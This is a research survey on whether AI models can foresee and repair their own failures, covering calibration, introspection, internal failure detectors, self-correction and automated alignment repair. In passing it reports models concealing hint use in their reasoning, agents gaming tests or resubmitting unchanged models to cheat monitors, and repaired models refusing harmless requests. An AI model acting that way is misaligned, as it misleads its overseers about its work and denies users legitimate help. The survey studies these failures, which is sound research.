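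*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested similar forecasts on longer tasks, in which a model types commands into a computer to configure systems or repair software. It compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with publicly available weights, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device. On 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the small models by 22 and 38. On 89 harder tasks, the overestimates were 15, 24 and 41 points, because all three models lowered their forecasts by less than their success rates fell.

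GLM-5.2 seems to be by far the best at predicting its own success, but on the easier tasks this was mainly because it solved more of them. A model that always expects to succeed will become better calibrated as it becomes more capable, even if it learns nothing about its own limits. GLM-5.2 solved about 73 per cent of the easier tasks and predicted about 86 per cent, while the weakest model solved 42 per cent and predicted about 80 per cent. On one of the harder tasks, both models predicted an 88 per cent chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and the weakest model never did.

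*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models and 36 people on a wide range of questions about themselves, other people and their surroundings. The best model scored about the same overall as a group of engineers. People misjudge themselves too, but most models were much worse than people at judging their own thinking and knowledge. The models were from the GPT-5 generation or older, so newer ones may do better.

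### Contracts that pay or cost a dollar

A forecast of failure is useful only if somebody acts on it. In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models programming contracts in sequences of nine, showing them how the earlier contracts in the sequence had turned out. A model earned $1 for completing a contract, lost $1 for failing and got nothing for declining. The researchers ran 512 sequences, choosing contracts so that a model had an even chance of being able to complete each one. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that judged its own ability perfectly would average 50 cents per contract.

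Some models learned from failure. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of its offers, and its profits had risen. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. All the models stayed overconfident, with average forecasts of success above 50 per cent even after repeated failures.

The models that made money did so mainly by becoming more cautious, since their ability to tell which contracts they could complete improved only slightly. Suppose that a model can complete 50 of 100 contracts. If it accepts them all, it earns $50 and loses $50. If it accepts only the 50 it rates most highly, and can complete 30 of them, it makes a profit of $10. It can do this without ranking the contracts any better than before, because it now turns down the ones it ranks lowest.

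The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, so their losses came from poor forecasts. This is fairly encouraging, because experience made several models less overconfident without any retraining. But experience did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, and several smaller models were worse at telling likely successes from likely failures after nine contracts than at the start. Better forecasts could also help a misbehaving system attempt only the attacks it was likely to complete.

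### Forecasts during the work and afterwards

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models forecast their own success better as they learn more about a task. They gave ten models 499 software problems and asked for a new forecast after every tool call, which is an action such as opening a file or running a program. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The study also measured discrimination, which is how well a model's forecasts separate the problems it will solve from those it will fail. The Claude Sonnet models' discrimination rose at first, because they quickly gained confidence on problems they would solve, but later fell below its starting level as they slowly gained confidence on problems they would fail. Discrimination improved in most of the OpenAI models. Models that reasoned at length before acting did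 not make better forecasts than models that did not.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found larger prediction errors on 100 difficult software tasks. They used a second copy of each model to estimate the first copy's chance of success before, during and after its work. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22 per cent of the tasks, but the copy that reviewed its finished work put its chance of success at 77 per cent on average.

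| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work | AUROC after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before they had seen any work than after an ordinary review of it. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the problem. In one case, the copy that saw only the task gave a 45 per cent chance of success, because the programmer would need the exact name of a setting and had nowhere to look it up. The copy that saw a tidy solution gave 82 per cent, but the solution failed.

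Forecasts made during the work changed a great deal but became little more informative. Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent three-quarters of the way through, which was below its actual success rate. The forecasts fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed, so a drop in confidence gave little warning of failure. In the earlier experiment, the Sonnet models had become more confident. The tasks there were different, and the models were judging their own work, whereas here a second copy was reading a record of somebody else's. Either difference might explain the contrast.

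### Looking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues got the best calibration by telling the reviewing copy to search for bugs before forecasting. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The search raised the cost of each review from 23 to 52 cents.

The instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts by 11 points for solutions that worked and by 12 for those that did not, so anyone with a record of earlier forecasts could have improved calibration by adjusting the original numbers. Gemini's and Claude's forecasts fell further when the solution was wrong, which suggests that the search was finding real faults, but the sample was too small to be sure.

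A bug search can also identify what developers need to repair, whereas a low estimate alone would only give them a reason to be careful. One solution was supposed to add an identifier to the search results of a library catalogue. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85 per cent chance of being correct. The reviewer that looked for bugs noticed that a later part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25 per cent.

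The experiment also gives a real example of monitors that share a weakness. Before the work began, the three models made the same forecast of success or failure on 87 per cent of the tasks, but only 13 per cent of these shared forecasts were right. When the models searched the finished work for bugs, they agreed on 44 per cent of the tasks, and 38 per cent of those shared judgements were right.

### Training a model to forecast

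Engineers can also train a model to make better forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model separately on three simulations, which involved household tasks, text adventures and online shopping. At each step, the model stated the probability *c* that it would eventually succeed. If *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, its reward for the forecast was

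1 − (*c* − *Y*)².

A model's average reward is highest when it states its true chance of success. If that chance is 30 per cent, a forecast of 30 per cent gets an average reward of 0.79, and a forecast of 90 per cent gets 0.43.

Training raised the model's AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Some of this gain did not require self-knowledge. A formula that used only the number of steps so far and the length of the model's output did better than the trained model in two of the three simulations, presumably because long attempts have often gone wrong. After Hathidara controlled for these two factors, the model's AUROC was still between 0.63 and 0.81.

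The trained model could recognise from its first step which tasks it would probably fail. It had more trouble telling which of several attempts at the same task would fail. Similarly, a student may know that she is bad at geometry, and so know when to ask for help, without knowing which of her proofs needs correcting.

### What a model predicts about its behaviour

Some failures have little to do with ability, as when an AI model knows the right answer but abandons it under pressure, or completes a task by cheating. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured such behaviour, along with plain ability, in nine evaluations. It tested six small or medium-sized models and three leading ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It tested each leading model both with and without extra reasoning, making twelve entries in total.

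In one evaluation, a model answers an exam question correctly and the tester then disputes the answer. The model gives in more often in some subjects than in others, and it has to predict how often it will give in for each. The researchers calculate the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means the predictions are no help.

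| Information available | Who or what supplies the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| Record of the model's behaviour in other cases | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The same record | A different model | +0.28 |
| Exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
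| Exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Exact test items | Other models, about themselves | +0.35 |
| Measured behaviour of other models | Simple average | +0.53 |

A model's predictions about its own behaviour were almost useless when it had only a description of the situation, and modestly accurate when it had seen the exact items. Its predictions were at least as accurate when it was asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of itself. Its behaviour was also closer to what other models predicted about themselves than to what it predicted about itself. The models seem to have relied on general knowledge of AI assistants rather than specific knowledge of themselves.

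How much the models differed from one another depended on the evaluation. They largely found the same exam subjects difficult, so only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation there was specific to a particular model, which left little individual behaviour to predict. In tests of whether agents violated policies, the figure was as high as 97 per cent, but the models still predicted themselves poorly. The model saw only the beginning of each long interaction in those tests, so the results would have been difficult to predict even with good self-knowledge.

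The models' predictions were also biased in their own favor. In the six evaluations where a high rate meant more harm, Blandfort and Pawar found that models working from a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. After the models had seen the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On the ability test, where a high score is good, naming the model raised the prediction instead. An engineer who wants to know whether a model will misbehave may therefore do better to ask it about AI agents in general, since the answer is about as accurate and less biased.

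The leading models did not predict themselves detectably better than the smaller ones. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, their correlations when predicting from a description were 0.02 higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17. A moderate improvement could have gone undetected, so the result does not rule out an effect of scale. Where the leading models did improve, it was in predicting AI assistants in general.

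### Learning from one's own record

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kinds of behaviour in the records, but the training changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their earlier behaviour. Models that had learned to predict how often they would do something in a type of situation also did not become better at predicting their response to particular items.

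If an AGI retrains itself to improve its self-model, the new self-model may be out of date as soon as the training ends. The AGI could repeat the process until its predictions matched its behaviour, but nobody has shown that they would converge.

It would be simpler to keep the record outside the model's weights and consult it when forecasting. The record would need updating after every change, but reading it would not alter the weights. In the experiment, a different model made better use of the record than the model that had produced it, with a correlation of +0.28 against +0.19. An AGI might therefore foresee its failures better by having an outside reader consult a good log than by relying on introspection.

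### Tests of introspection

Other experiments have found some signs that models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outsider with the same records would lack. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer simple questions about what they would do, such as "Would your answer be an odd or an even number?" A model usually predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same facts about it. Llama 3.1 70B beat GPT-4o by 17 percentage points at predicting Llama's behaviour, even though GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. When the researchers trained a model to behave differently, its predictions about itself changed accordingly.

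This ability had limits. After training, GPT-4o still answered only 49 per cent of the questions about itself correctly, up from 33 per cent. The models had difficulty when a question depended on a long output, such as a story, and the training did not transfer to related tasks. Blandfort and Pawar suggest why such models might still fail at the broader predictions tested in their own study. A model may work out its answer to one short question internally and then report whether that answer is an odd number. But how often it gives in to pressure is a pattern across thousands of conversations, which it doesn't compute while answering a single question.

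Later studies disagree about privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) asked two models of about 8 billion weights to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own and each other's answers. Each model predicted the other's answers as well as the other predicted its own. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped others predict its behaviour more than a different model's explanation did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, cites a study by Song and colleagues in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, than that of other models. Privileged access, if it exists, probably covers only some facts.

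In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested introspection by interfering with a model's internal activity. To get an internal pattern for "all caps", he recorded the activity produced by text in capital letters and subtracted the activity produced by ordinary text. He then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 replied at once that it did, and that the thought seemed to involve loudness or shouting. The model had not yet written anything unusual, so it could not have inferred this from its own output.

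The two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the injected idea about 20 per cent of the time under the most favourable settings. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that models may invent some of the details in their replies. The experiment also placed the models in a very unnatural situation. It is still more relevant to finding faults than a question about odd numbers, because the model had to notice that something was wrong inside it.

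An alarm that detects only 20 per cent of tampering cases may still be useful if it never goes off by mistake, because engineers can be certain of tampering when it sounds. Its silence, however, is almost no reassurance. If one system in ten has been tampered with, silence lowers the probability of tampering only from 10 per cent to about 8.

### Failure signals inside a model

Researchers can also look for signs of failure in a model's internal activity rather than in what it says. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) built a small neural network called Gnosis that reads a language model's hidden states and attention patterns. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that represent the text as the model processes it, and attention patterns record how strongly each part of the text draws on the others. Gnosis learns to estimate the probability that a new answer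 is correct by training on many answers already marked right or wrong.

Gnosis's AUROC across four models ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 on competition mathematics and from 0.83 to 0.89 on general-knowledge questions. The researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model, to judge the written answers. Gnosis usually did better, but on one OpenAI model's mathematics answers it scored 0.85 and Gemini scored 0.92. Gnosis can also spot many failures from an unfinished answer, which would let a system stop early and try something else.

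These scores are much higher than those of the models that forecast their own success on software tasks, but the comparison isn't fair. Gnosis judges answers that a model is writing or has written, whereas the hardest forecasts are made before any work begins. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that signs of correctness are easier to read from a model's activity after it has solved a problem than before. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) obtained an AUROC of only 0.59 from activity just before the answer. So more accurate detection may leave less warning time.

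Gnosis is also not evidence that the model understands its own failures, because it is a separate network and the model cannot use its estimate unless engineers pass it on. A version of Gnosis trained on a small model worked nearly as well on larger models of the same family, with an AUROC of 0.93 instead of 0.96 for one of them on mathematics. Related models therefore seem to share some signs of failure.

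### Why a model may not report what it contains

Internal signals are often more accurate than a model's stated confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined a small model that forecasts the answers to questions about future events. When the model's stated confidence was 93 per cent, it was right 70 per cent of the time, and when its stated confidence was 75 per cent, it was right only 44 per cent of the time. Estimates that a simple tool derived from the model's internal activity had less than half the calibration error, 0.044 against 0.093. The comparison somewhat favours the internal estimates, because the tool was trained on known outcomes that could also have been used to adjust the stated figures.

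A model can fail to report internal signs of an error because its words depend on only some of its internal activity. Similarly, a mechanic may recognise a fault from a car engine's vibration, but no warning light will come on unless a sensor detects it. Training rewards a language model for producing good text, but it does not necessarily connect every internal sign of an error to the part of the model that states its confidence.

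*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) studied chains of reasoning in which one step contained a corrupted value. The model's internal activity clearly distinguished corrupted chains from sound ones, but its stated confidence depended on whether the final answer looked plausible, not on this internal signal.

In some models, the internal signals for accuracy and for stated confidence may be almost independent. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work by Miao and Ungar, who found that the two signals lie at right angles to each other, so a change in one need not affect the other. The paper also reports that some small models give near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

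Training may also teach a model to deny what it detects. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the injection experiment on models with public weights and traced how their internal parts produce the answer. Some parts produce a "No" by default, and others suppress it if they respond strongly enough to the injected pattern. The researchers then removed the internal pattern associated with refusing requests, because models learn during training to deny having thoughts. In one model, this raised detection from 11 to 64 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7 per cent, so much of the information needed for detection was already in the model.

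A model's fluent explanation of an answer does not show how the model actually reached it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted hints in a prompt. The models used the hints to choose their answers but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning. The paper compares this with classic psychology experiments in which people confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices.

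An AGI that could inspect and change itself might use its internal signs of failure by building something like Gnosis and checking the output before it acted. It would have to keep updating that tool as its internal activity changed.

### Failures that no test includes

In all these experiments, people decided in advance what counted as a failure. Automatic tests checked the programs, and researchers chose which kinds of misbehaviour to measure. The marking may still be wrong, and a test that rejects some correct programs will make a model look more overconfident than it is. An AGI would also have to foresee failures that nobody had thought to test for, and a reader like Gnosis could easily miss a kind of mistake that was absent from its examples.

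Most of the forecasts were also too vague to guide a repair. The reviewer of the library catalogue predicted how a task was likely to go wrong, but few of these experiments measured how often a model could do the same.

Small samples provide little evidence about rare disasters, as with the surgeon's first 100 patients. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, which Blandfort and Pawar could not rule out.

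The models in these tests mostly kept the same weights, whereas an AGI that kept learning would need to check its forecasts repeatedly. This might be quick for ordinary tasks, since the software tasks in the study by Kaddour and colleagues took at most about 15 minutes each. But if a mistake took ten years to do any harm, the AGI would have changed many times before it learned whether its forecast was right.

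## Experiments on whether AI systems can repair known failures

A system that foresees a failure still has to correct it. Researchers have tested correction separately by giving AI systems mistakes or faults that someone has already identified. A model may be able to correct an answer it is working on, repair a lasting fault in another model, or change itself without creating a new fault, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

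### Correcting an answer in progress

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. In one version, the researchers stopped the process as soon as an answer was right. In the other, the models had to decide whether to keep an answer.

| Questions and model | First answer correct | After two reviews without help | When reviews stop at a correct answer |
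|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| School mathematics, GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| Common sense, GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| Common sense, GPT-4 | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The models could often produce a better answer but could not tell when they needed one. When GPT-3.5 was not told which of its answers were wrong, it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. Some of the improvement when models were told required no insight, because on a multiple-choice question they could just try another option.

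Whether a review helps depends on how often the model is right to begin with. If it is right with probability *p*, and a review corrects a fraction *r* of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction *s* of its right ones, accuracy improves only if

(1 − *p*)*r* > *ps*.

If a reviewer corrects 30 per cent of wrong answers and spoils 5 per cent of right ones, a model that starts at 60 per cent accuracy will rise to 69 per cent, but one that starts at 90 per cent will fall to 88.5 per cent. At 99 per cent, a reviewer with the same correction rate would have to spoil fewer than one right answer in 330 to raise accuracy. A highly reliable AGI would therefore need a reviewer that very rarely spoils right answers.

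A strong model's remaining errors may also be harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models, including GPT-3.5, corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper suggests that strong models make "deeper" errors, though the models it tested are now old.

Newer reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, which gives them more opportunity to correct themselves. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted errors into this reasoning. Qwen3-4B, a small model, openly recovered from 43 per cent of the errors in one set of mathematics problems and 82 per cent in another. In a further 20 and 11 per cent of cases, respectively, it reached the right answer even though the error remained in its written reasoning.

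Models in the R1 family usually made such hidden corrections. On the first set of problems, they left the error in place but still gave the right answer in 55 to 78 per cent of cases, and corrected it openly in fewer than 6 per cent. An engineer who read the reasoning could not tell whether the model had corrected the error or reached the right answer by luck. Models may also notice inserted errors more easily than their own.

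Another approach makes errors easier to find. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tested a method that divides reasoning into steps, looks for the first faulty one and starts again from the step before it. The method improved accuracy overall without outside help, whereas earlier self-correction systems could make more correct answers wrong than they fixed. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) cites several studies in which models had trouble recognising their own mistakes, particularly in complex reasoning.

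Outside feedback can avoid much of this difficulty. A coding assistant can run its code, and an AGI in charge of a chemical tank can read the thermometer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) warns that success with such feedback does not show that a model can recognise its mistakes without it. The distinction may not matter to a factory owner, as long as the thermometer works and measures the right thing.

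### Keeping a conclusion despite a warning

Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that requiring a system to give up any conclusion it judges to be unjustified can make it worse at distinguishing good reasoning from bad, even though the rule seems reasonable. Epistemic akrasia means believing something while also believing that one is not justified in believing it.

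In Agolli's main example, an AI agent correctly concludes a program has a security hole. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually flawed, but does not identify an error. The part of the agent that judges its own reasoning accepts the warning, yet the agent still believes the hole exists.

People usually cannot tell which warnings are misleading, so they do best to defer to a critic who is usually right. An AI agent might have an advantage, because an internal signal of sound reasoning could influence which conclusions it keeps, even though the agent cannot use that signal when it assesses itself. Experiments have found signs of error inside models that are missing from what the models report.

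Agolli illustrates the argument with 1,000 conclusions that have drawn a warning, of which 100 rest on sound reasoning and 900 do not. The internal signal is present for 95 of the sound conclusions and 45 of the unsound ones. An agent earns a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each unsound one it keeps. An agent that drops every conclusion scores zero, while one that keeps only the 140 with the signal scores 50.

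Now suppose that the agent's self-assessment draws on other information and judges 920 of the 1,000 conclusions correctly. It rejects 101 of the 140 that the agent wants to keep, but most of these rejections are wrong, because 57 of the 101 conclusions are sound. Giving up all 101 would lower the score from 50 to 37.

Its objections are still useful, because 44 of the 101 conclusions it rejects are unsound, compared with one of the 39 it approves. Agolli therefore recommends that a negative self-assessment trigger a check or delay an action, but not automatically make the agent abandon its belief.

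The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. If keeping an unsound conclusion loses three points instead of one, following the signal alone scores −40, whereas following both the signal and the self-assessment scores 35. An AGI deciding whether its repair of a reactor is safe would be closer to the case with the three-point penalty. Agolli acknowledges that nobody has shown that a present system has the required kind of signal.

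Agolli also points out that a conflict between an agent's conclusion and its self-assessment does not show which one needs repair. In another example, an auditing agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger are not unique. The agent correctly rejects this conclusion in its self-assessment and should drop it. Rewarding agreement between conclusions and self-assessments could correct the agent's reasoning, but it could also train the agent to approve every conclusion in its self-assessments.

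### Ten faults in other models

Correcting one answer does not change the model's weights, so the same mistake may return in the next conversation. A lasting repair usually requires more training. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an AI agent that retrains other models to reduce faults such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested automated repair on ten faults.

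They chose faults that researchers had studied widely and that a model in public use might plausibly have. The ten faults were sycophancy, obeying disguised harmful requests, following instructions hidden in documents, seeking power, lying under pressure, making unsupported claims, social bias, violating privacy, gaming a stated goal and concealing uncertainty. For each fault, they picked a small model (2 to 7 billion weights) with plenty of room for improvement.

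Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and submitted its code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result. The agents saw one another's results and could continue for up to 48 hours. The rules forbade using the test questions or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

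Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one each method closed. If *b* is the original score, *s* the new score and 1 a perfect score, this fraction is

(*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*).

A model that improves from 60 to 90 per cent has closed 75 per cent of its gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five tests. The mean counts as zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by improving on only one test.

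According to Anthropic, which makes Claude and supported the study, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had not known about. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke each fault, the repaired models did better than the originals in almost every comparison.

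Having several tests was important. When a team of agents worked with only one test of resistance to hidden instructions, its best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that test. The same method closed only 2 per cent of the gap on a second test and widened it by 12 per cent on a third. The agents had raised the score without repairing much of the underlying fault.

The agents also did not have to find the faults, because their instructions defined the behaviour to correct, named the tests, gave the model's score on each and suggested how to improve it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have no target when a failure is too new or rare to have a test. They propose training a forecaster on the failures of past models to predict those of the next generation, which would be a form of foresight. They first titled the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment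 Failures*, and the new title more accurately limits the claim to failures that people already understand well.

### One human attempt against 150 automated ones

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven.

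On lying under pressure, the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap over several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20 per cent. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage because it sets their best methods against average human ideas. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did 20 per cent better than the best human one.

The researchers also had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from each attempt. The agents' reported score was the best of about 150, so some of it was probably luck. People who could run their own experiments for two days might have done much better. However, the agents did about equally well with or without a human idea to start from, so they do not seem to have needed one for faults of this kind.

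Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and each researcher earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not including the processors that trained the models. One researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200. If the tests already exist, repairing a fault like these may take only a couple of days. For a new fault, somebody would first have to build a test and check that it measured the right behaviour.

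### What the repairs damaged

Repairing one failure can damage a model's other abilities, so Chen and colleagues tested each retrained model's general knowledge, mathematics and ability to follow precise instructions. They rejected a method only if the 95 per cent confidence interval for a score fell entirely below the original model's interval. Because each test had only a few hundred questions, a method could lower a score by up to about 11 to 13 percentage points without being rejected.

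The models' instruction-following scores fell after all ten of the reported repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop could be due to chance, but ten independent results would all fall by chance only about once in 1,000 times. The results were not fully independent, since they shared questions and some shared a model. Still, the pattern suggests a real loss, and the claim in Anthropic's summary that the repairs worked "without degrading capabilities" is too strong.

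In two longer experiments, twelve agents spent a week correcting ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once in a larger model, with 32 billion weights in one experiment and 72 billion in the other. Improving one kind of behaviour seldom made another significantly worse. The main side effect was that the models began to refuse harmless requests.

The researchers rejected 73 versions of the 32-billion-weight model, 69 of them at least partly because they refused too much. The highest-scoring of these scored 48 points for safety, while the best version that passed every check scored 22. An agent that looked only at the safety score would have chosen the overcautious model. Chen and colleagues caught the problem because they knew a model can easily appear safer by refusing more, and had prepared a check for it. They could have missed a side effect that nobody had expected.

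### Systems that change themselves

The agents in these experiments repaired other models, so their own judgement stayed the same. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

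This is encouraging for an AGI that needs to repair a more capable successor. But Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the same kind of audit score used to measure its success, which may have favoured it in the comparison. The early Opus version had already received some safety training, and the audit covered only ten faults.

When a system repairs itself, the fault may also affect its judgement of the repair. Agolli cites several experiments in which a model's own verdicts guided its training. Africa and Ting found that when a model's grades for its own work determined its rewards, the grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model for a long time to agree with the majority of its own answers, and its performance suddenly collapsed. Chen and colleagues mention a similar danger, that training a model to be more consistent can strengthen its existing bad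 tendencies.

Some systems already rewrite parts of themselves. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists the Darwin Gödel Machine, which builds an archive of programming agents that modify their own code. It keeps agents according to their scores on two programming tests. Parts of the search process do not change, which limits what an agent can do to the process that selects it.

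But this selection can detect a new fault only if the fault lowers a programming score. An agent might rewrite itself to solve more problems and, as a result, become careless about deleting other people's files. If no test involves such files, the careless agent will replace the careful one. This is a realistic danger, since the models that refused harmless requests also scored higher on the measure their makers wanted to improve.

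An AGI could reduce the risk by modifying a copy of itself and having the unmodified version test the copy before replacing anything. Rerunning every test the AGI had ever passed would protect against old faults returning, though the tester might share a blind spot with the copy.

The experiments by Chen and colleagues had a similar weakness, because the monitors and the agents both ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a lucky score. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal it in its written reasoning. But Anthropic warns that future models may not do so.

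### Problems that come without a test

An unfamiliar fault may require open-ended research, where nobody knows beforehand what score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on this kind of research by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then judged the results as they would a submission to a leading AI conference.

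Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering themselves, except for one software bug that the researchers had to fix. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed computers. But they chose poor data, tested promising ideas too briefly and drew conclusions that their evidence did not support. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours.

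The agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and the reviews raised several of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have reconsidered their data or methods. Agolli's auditing agent similarly kept its conclusion despite having a correct objection to it. The agents had time to do better, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

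The sample was only two papers, the judges knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar problems, so the failures were not limited to one model. The quality of the AI reviewers is less clear, because the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft and might have rejected a good paper too.

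The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were open about their weak results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a more dangerous possibility, in which AI safety research looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. An AGI that wrongly believed it had repaired itself would have no reason to pause or use another stopgap.

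A test that can identify a successful repair also helps make up for an agent's unreliability, because the agent can try several times and keep an attempt that passes. Suppose an agent has the same chance of going wrong in every hour of work and completes half of its eight-hour repairs. It would complete 80 per cent of repairs that take 2.6 hours, and 99 per cent of those that take about seven minutes. If it makes five independent attempts at an eight-hour repair, however, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97 per cent. The agents that repaired the ten faults could use their scores to pick the best attempt. With an unfamiliar fault and no test, an AGI might produce a correct repair among its five attempts and still install an incorrect one.

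## Warnings and repairs in accidents outside AI

Experiments on AI models usually test foresight or repair alone, and a mistake in them does little harm. The people who run power stations, aircraft and stock markets have had to do both together for decades, with lives or money at risk. Researchers have studied their accidents closely but disagree about whether even a very careful organisation can avoid them.

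### Normal accidents

In 1979 more than half of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. According to *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any of them on its own, but together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency cooling water, which made matters worse. The whole core might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours later had not seen what was wrong.

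The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory from this accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised 1999), he argues that a major accident is almost inevitable in a system that has both complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts can affect one another in ways that no designer planned and no operator can quickly understand. In a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another, for example, a fault may first show up somewhere that seems unrelated. Coupling is tight when the system has so little slack that one failure soon causes the next, and operators have few ways to delay it or work around it. Perrow calls the resulting accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

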